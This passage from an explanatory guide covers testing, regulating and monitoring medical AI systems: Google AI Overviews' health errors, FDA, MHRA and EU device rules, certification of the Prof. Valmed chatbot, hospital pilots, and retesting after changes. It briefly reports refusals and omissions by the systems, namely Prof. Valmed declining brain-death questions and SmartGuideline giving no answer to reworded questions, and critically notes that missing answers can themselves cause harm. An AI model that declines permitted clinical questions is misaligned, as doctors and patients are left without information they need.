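Patients usually have no medical training and no record or colleague to consult, so the rates at which doctors catch errors don't apply to them. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe responses to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. In *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Diaz (2026) reports on a *Nature* study of a newer product, a Google health agent, which found safety gaps in 17%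 of its summaries.

The best-documented errors in public use involve Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of their health advice. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that the advice included dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned figures that were not adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), so a person with an abnormal result could have read it as healthy. The figures may well have been correct for some people, as with the prolactin limit that misled GPT-4o, but a patient is less likely than a doctor to ask which people they apply to.

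Search Engine Journal lists further examples. One overview named the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice."

Google removed the overviews for two exact searches, which asked for the normal ranges of liver blood tests and liver function tests. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* reports that the removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. Overviews still appeared at first when the Guardian tried "lft reference range" and a similar phrase. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it makes broad improvements when overviews miss context, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*.

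Blocking a phrase stops one question from producing an overview but does not fix the cause of the error. In September 2026, eight months later, Agnoli and colleagues still found overviews giving health advice that the cited pages did not support. After any such error, the developer should add varied rewordings of the question to the test set and run them all after each repair.

Warnings offer patients limited protection. Google says its AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that the Guardian found the company plays these warnings down. Nobody knows how many people acted on incorrect summaries. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when incorrect advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no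 way to report it.

A developer of a patient-facing system should therefore test it with members of the public and measure what they decide to do. The 74-year-old would probably not type "transient ischemic attack" but might ask, "my arm went numb for ten minutes on Tuesday but it's fine now, should I worry?" If the answer accurately explains transient ischemic attacks but the person still decides to wait for a routine appointment, the test should count that as a failure.

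## Approval, supervised introduction and monitoring

A system that does well in tests with clinicians may still need official certification before a hospital can use it. Whether it does depends mainly on what the developer says the system is for, who will use it and, especially in the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis of its advice.

### When the system counts as a medical device

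The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a guideline or a peer-reviewed study.
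3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A system that answers a doctor's question about the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery could meet all four criteria, since the FDA lists matching a patient's information to practice guidelines among its examples of software that can fall outside its device rules. The radiologist's written finding of a 75% narrowing counts as medical information. If the system measured the narrowing from the scan itself, it would be a device because it would be analyzing an image. It would also be a device if it advised the patient directly, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

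Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device, because the FDA assumes that a clinician making a time-critical decision will not have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that uses a radiologist's report to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke center is therefore a device. The carotid decision allows several days, so it probably does not count as time-critical, but the guidance gives no general limit in hours.

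The FDA also treats software as a device if it gives a specific instruction rather than a list of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. This matters for retrieval systems because a guideline often recommends one treatment.

The FDA recommends that software identify its sources, for example with a guideline's date or version, and point out missing patient information so that readers can review its advice. The software should also put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments is a device because it neither provides the full study reports nor shows which studies best match the patient. The FDA also expects sources to be independently verified as accurate and reliable. An open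 web search that returns blogs would probably not meet this standard.

Meeting the review criterion does not mean that clinicians will catch errors, as the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues showed.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether software is a medical device by starting from its intended purpose, as stated in its labels, instructions and advertising. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) explains this general test, although it mainly concerns software that writes up consultations. Software that only gives professionals reference information may not be a device, because they rely on their own knowledge to make decisions. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments for a patient generally is a device, particularly if users cannot see its reasoning.

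A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt software from medical device rules if its advertising implies otherwise. In one of the MHRA's examples, a program that only summarizes consultations is not a medical device, but an identical program becomes one when its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning." A device that provides decisive information for a diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body.

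Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can review. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class IIb or III if a decision could lead to surgery, serious deterioration or death. These rules also apply in Northern Ireland.

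The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably apply to different versions of the carotid system. A regulator would look at the actual product and its advertising.

| What the system does | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a doctor guideline passages without advice | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Recommends a treatment to a doctor and shows its sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Probably a device | Probably a device |
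| Recommends a treatment to the patient | Device | Device | Device |
| Measures the narrowing from a scan | Device | Device | Device |

AI medical devices that need outside certification in the EU will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. AI-enabled medical devices fall under the later date, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

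Some of the requirements may be reduced before then. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. The amended act already requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use.

### What certification shows

Prof. Valmed, a subscription chatbot for health professionals, searches a private collection of guidelines, official documents and studies. It is the first product based on a language model to receive a CE mark for retrieving medical information. The mark means a product meets EU requirements. Prof. Valmed is in class IIb, for devices of medium to high risk.

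*Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on the 130 Düsseldorf neurology questions, using the most common grade from four attempts at each question.

| Grade | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 76.2% |
| Inaccurate | 19 | 14.6% |
| Wrong | 9 | 6.9% |
| Refused | 3 | 2.3% |

With 130 questions, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers is about 4% to 13%. Prof. Valmed did about equally well on patient cases (76.9% correct) and knowledge questions (75.4%), whereas GPT-4o with a guideline store had done worse on cases than on knowledge questions. Prof. Valmed's grade varied between attempts on 17 questions.

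Kirschner and colleagues compared these results with those of 16 systems from the two earlier Düsseldorf studies. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which used a guideline store or whitelisting. It did significantly worse than one, Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro restricted to the American Academy of Neurology's sites. Six others scored higher, but those differences could be due to chance.

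All three of Prof. Valmed's refusals concerned brain death, where a wrong answer could be especially dangerous. No other system refused a question. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the refusals may be a deliberate safety feature, possibly connected with certification. But the benchmark contains ten questions on each guideline, so Prof. Valmed apparently answered the other seven on brain death. The comparisons left out the refused questions, so refusing did not count for or against Prof. Valmed.

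Kirschner and colleagues put their questions to the product in June 2025, 14 months before the study appeared, so the results describe an old version. The questions and sample answers were already public, so they may have been in the language model's training data. The questions also came from American guidelines, which can differ from the European advice the product's users need.

Certification shows that a product has met the legal requirements for its class and stated purpose. It also gives the hospital a manufacturer with a legal duty to monitor the product and report serious incidents. It does not show that the product is more accurate than its uncertified competitors. When Kirschner and colleagues wrote, neither the methods nor the results of Prof. Valmed's certification tests were public, so a hospital could not look up the product's error rate in them. A hospital should therefore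 ask the manufacturer for those results and also test the product with its own questions.

Certification can also slow improvement. Public information described Prof. Valmed as based on GPT-4, and Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the approval process makes it harder to switch to newer models.

### Two hospitals' experience

Yuksel (2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built into its electronic patient record. Texas Children's Hospital introduced a much narrower one, called Brainy McSynapse, in its pediatric neurology division. Guzman Karlsson, Wells and colleagues report the results in a conference abstract, *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*.

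| | Brussels | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Patient records, hospital and regional documents, medical literature | Neurology handbook, treatment algorithms, professional guidelines |
| Language model | Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own servers | GPT-4.1, through Microsoft Copilot Studio |
| Users | 28 physicians in the pilot, then 1,028 users | 37 |
| Use | 482 conversations in one month, then 14,910 in five months | 414 queries |
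| Common requests | Summaries, finding information, drafting notes | Drug doses and treatment protocols |

In Brussels, the pilot covered nine specialties, and 64% of the physicians used the assistant daily. They averaged about 17 conversations each in the month. After the hospital-wide release, the average fell to about three per user per month, but total use rose to six times the pilot's level. A pilot with keen users can therefore be a poor guide to how ordinary staff will use the assistant.

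In Texas, 74% of queries came after hours, so a trial held only during the day would have missed most of the use. After hours, fewer colleagues are available to question a wrong answer. Common topics included brain death protocols and status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs immediate treatment. The FDA's reasoning about time-critical decisions suggests that a doctor treating such a seizure may have no time to review the sources.

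User satisfaction in Texas was 75%. Most unsatisfactory answers came from gaps in the source collection, while technical errors were rare (2%). The team could use the failed queries to identify which documents to add. A committee that included nurses, pharmacists, ethicists, educators and informatics specialists oversaw the project, and staff received training in using AI.

Neither usage nor satisfaction measures accuracy. Doctors may keep using a fast system that is sometimes wrong, and may be satisfied with a wrong answer that cites a convincing passage. Yuksel concludes that hospitals can integrate language models safely with strong safeguards and clear oversight. The Brussels figures show that staff will use such a system, but they do not show that it is safe.

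### Releasing the system in stages

Professional and official advice favors introducing language models cautiously. *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) summarizes the American Academy of Neurology's position statement. The academy hopes that these models will reduce paperwork and help measure the quality of care, but it regards them as powerful, immature tools that need rigorous validation and ethical oversight.

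In Britain, the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare advised the government in September in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). Its proposals include staged introduction, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The proposals are not binding, and the government planned to respond separately.

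A hospital has to turn such principles into specific decisions. The table shows what these decisions might be for a clinic that treats carotid narrowing. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Clinical owner | A named stroke physician, with a deputy, approves changes and can switch the system off |
| Permitted uses | Clinic doctors may ask what guidelines advise for adults; emergencies, drug doses and use by patients are excluded |
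| Error thresholds | At most 3% wrong answers and no unexplained severe error |
| Silent trial | The system answers four weeks of real questions, but the treating doctors do not see the answers |
| Limited pilot | Ten doctors use it for eight weeks, including nights, and reviewers grade every answer |
| Stop rule | The owner switches it off if it shows another patient's data, contributes to serious harm or exceeds an error threshold |
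| Incident reporting | One click saves the question, passages, answer and software versions, and the owner reviews each report within a working day |

The owner should be a clinician with time set aside for the job, because deciding whether an error is dangerous takes medical judgment. The software should enforce the permitted uses where it can. For example, if questions about drug doses are excluded, it should decline to answer them and refer the doctor to the hospital's usual source.

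In the silent trial, doctors still get their answers from guidelines and colleagues, and reviewers later compare these with the system's answers. This exposes problems that a prepared test may miss, such as a record that loads too late or a question that depends on an earlier message. Reviewers need a rule for alerting the doctors if they discover that a patient is in danger.

The hospital should set its error thresholds before seeing any results, and it should count missing answers as well as wrong ones. A test described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* shows why. In this program, developers and the regulator examine new products together. Doctors compared answers from GPT-4o with those from SmartGuideline, which retrieves advice from NICE guidelines and a British drug reference.

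| Version tested | System | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| Early | GPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| Later | GPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The early version's strict safety rules made it fail when a question used slightly different wording. The later version still had this problem with some questions. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria."

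The testers scored each system's risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, which is low, and GPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, which is high. They gave the omissions the lowest severity score, reasoning that a missing answer gives a doctor nothing to act on. That score is too low when the doctor has no other source at hand, because doing nothing can itself be a severe error, as in many of the NOHARM cases.

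The Airlock test also required an investigation into the cause of any hallucination that could change a diagnosis or treatment. A hospital can adopt the same rule for its pilot.

A pilot can miss rare harm, so the hospital has to keep checking answers after the full release. Even if reviewers had graded all 482 conversations in the Brussels pilot and found none harmful, the harmful rate could still have been as high as about 0.6% by the earlier 3/n rule. At that rate, about 93 of the 14,910 later conversations would have been harmful.

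### When users stop reporting errors

In Brussels, staff gave less feedback after the hospital-wide release than during the pilot, even though they used the assistant far more. Yuksel suggests that routine use makes people less likely to report voluntarily, and that hospitals therefore need automated monitoring too.

In a hypothetical example, 2% of answers are wrong both during the pilot and afterwards, and users notice half of these errors. During the pilot they report 30% of the errors they notice, but only 3% once they are used to the system.

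| | Pilot month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 |
| Errors that users notice | 5 | 30 |
| Expected reports | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The number of wrong answers rises sixfold while reports fall by 40%. A manager who saw only the reports might think the system had improved. If the error rate then doubled to 4%, the hospital would expect 1.8 reports a month instead of 0.9, a difference too small to notice. Readers also don't report wrong answers that convince them, such as an outdated recommendation with a genuine citation.

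A random sample avoids these problems because it does not depend on anyone noticing an error. Suppose reviewers grade 200 answers a month and normally find 2% wrong, or about four. The hospital could suspend the system whenever they find nine or more. If the true rate stayed at 2%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. If the rate rose to 6%, reviewers would find nine or more in about 85% of months.

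Such a sample will miss errors confined to a rare disease, so reviewers should also examine answers on high-risk topics. Automated signals can help them choose which answers to examine. The Texas team tracked how often users opened citations or repeated a question, and found that repeated questions clustered around unusual dosing cases. A doctor who rewords a question three times has probably not received a useful answer, even if they don't file a report. The hospital could also watch for sudden changes in the rate of refusals, the age of the cited documents or the share of answers without citations.

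### Keeping other patients' records out

A system that searches patient records can give a doctor accurate information about the wrong person. Similarity search does not prevent this, because many patients have almost identical notes. If the system retrieves a note recording that another patient's symptoms began three weeks ago, its answer could wrongly state that a 74-year-old patient's 14-day window for surgery has closed.

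The software should select the patient's records by identity number before it compares any embeddings. If it searches everyone's records first and discards other patients' passages afterwards, all five of the top passages may belong to other people, leaving the language model with no passages to use. A separate program should recheck the identity number on every passage before it enters the prompt.

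Other routes need attention too:

- A doctor may open a second patient's record in the same conversation, while the first patient's details are still in the prompt.
- The system may save an answer to speed up repeated questions and then show it for the wrong patient.
- A clerk may have filed a letter in the wrong record, where the identity filter will accept it.
- A user may obtain notes through the assistant that the hospital's access rules would otherwise hide.

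Starting a new conversation for each patient prevents the first problem. To test for the others, the hospital can create fictional patients whose records contain unique invented words, then check that these words never appear in answers about anyone else. Passing the test does not rule out rare leaks, so the identity check has to be a fixed rule in the software, not an instruction that the language model might not follow.

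Running the system on the hospital's own servers, as in Brussels, keeps patient data from going to an outside AI company but does not prevent mix-ups inside the hospital. Wunsch and Hier warn that language models can also memorize and reveal personal information. They recommend encryption, records of who accessed what, and using no more data than necessary.

These precautions partly conflict with the need to trace errors. To find out why an answer was wrong, reviewers need the full prompt, which may contain sensitive notes. The hospital should limit who can read logged prompts and delete them after a set period. When it removes a document from a patient's record, it should also delete the passages and embeddings made from that document.

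### What to retest after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. The system should record the version of each part with every answer, and the developer should know which tests to repeat when a part changes.

| Change | What to rebuild | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Nothing in the index | All answers, including citations, refusals and resistance to false or hidden instructions |
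| Embedding model | The embeddings of every passage | Hit rate and similarity cut-offs, then all answers |
| Source documents | The passages and embeddings of the changed documents | Questions on the changed topic and a sample of others |
| Passage splitting | All passages and their embeddings | Hit rate, especially where advice has exceptions, then all answers |
| Prompt or reranker | Nothing in the index | All answers |

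Changing the documents can affect what is retrieved for questions on other topics, because a new passage may push an old one out of the top-k. The change also slightly alters BM25's word weights. After replacing a guideline, the developer should confirm that the new advice appears and the old advice no longer does.

A new embedding model requires a complete rebuild because each model has its own way of arranging texts. Suppose two models each give two numbers per text:

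| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a patient with symptoms | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Right passage | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wrong passage | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

When the same model embeds both the question and the passages, the right passage has a cosine similarity of 1 with the question and the wrong one has 0. But if the developer embeds questions with the new model and keeps the old passage embeddings, the question (0, 1) scores 0 with the right passage and 1 with the wrong one, so the search returns the wrong advice.

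If a new model applies the same rotation R to every embedding from the old model, similarities within the new model are unchanged, because (Rq) · (Rp) = q · p. But a search that compares new query embeddings with old passage embeddings computes (Rq) · p, which can be very different from q · p. Real models differ by more than a rotation. If their embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, such as 768 and 1,024, the software will usually stop with an error. It is more dangerous when the numbers match, because the search continues to run and returns poor results.

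When the embedding model changes, rebuilding only part of the index does not work, because the scores of old and new passages would not be comparable. The developer should build a second index from the original text, test it beside the old one and then switch all searches at once. Keeping the old index and embedding model for a few weeks lets the developer switch back.

A company that runs a language model over the internet may update it without the hospital's knowledge, and Kirschner and colleagues point out that users may not notice updates to a product like Prof. Valmed. The contract should require notice of updates and, where possible, fix the version. The hospital can also run the same small set of questions every day and investigate if the answers suddenly differ. Wording varies even without an update, so the hospital should compare the recommendation, dose and conditions in each answer.

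A change can also alter the system's legal position. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess a product with every change, because a new feature may turn reference software into a medical device. In the EU, a type of high-risk AI system already on the market before the AI Act's requirements begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly after that date. The rule avoids sudden withdrawals but gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old language model.

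Agreeing on future changes in advance can ease this problem. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* describes predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out before release what it may change, within what limits and how it will test the result. Changes within the plan do not need a full reassessment. The MHRA supports such plans, although UK device law does not yet formally include them. For the carotid system, a plan might let the manufacturer replace a guideline with its publisher's next edition once the tests pass, but require a new assessment before the system covers another disease or starts advising patients.
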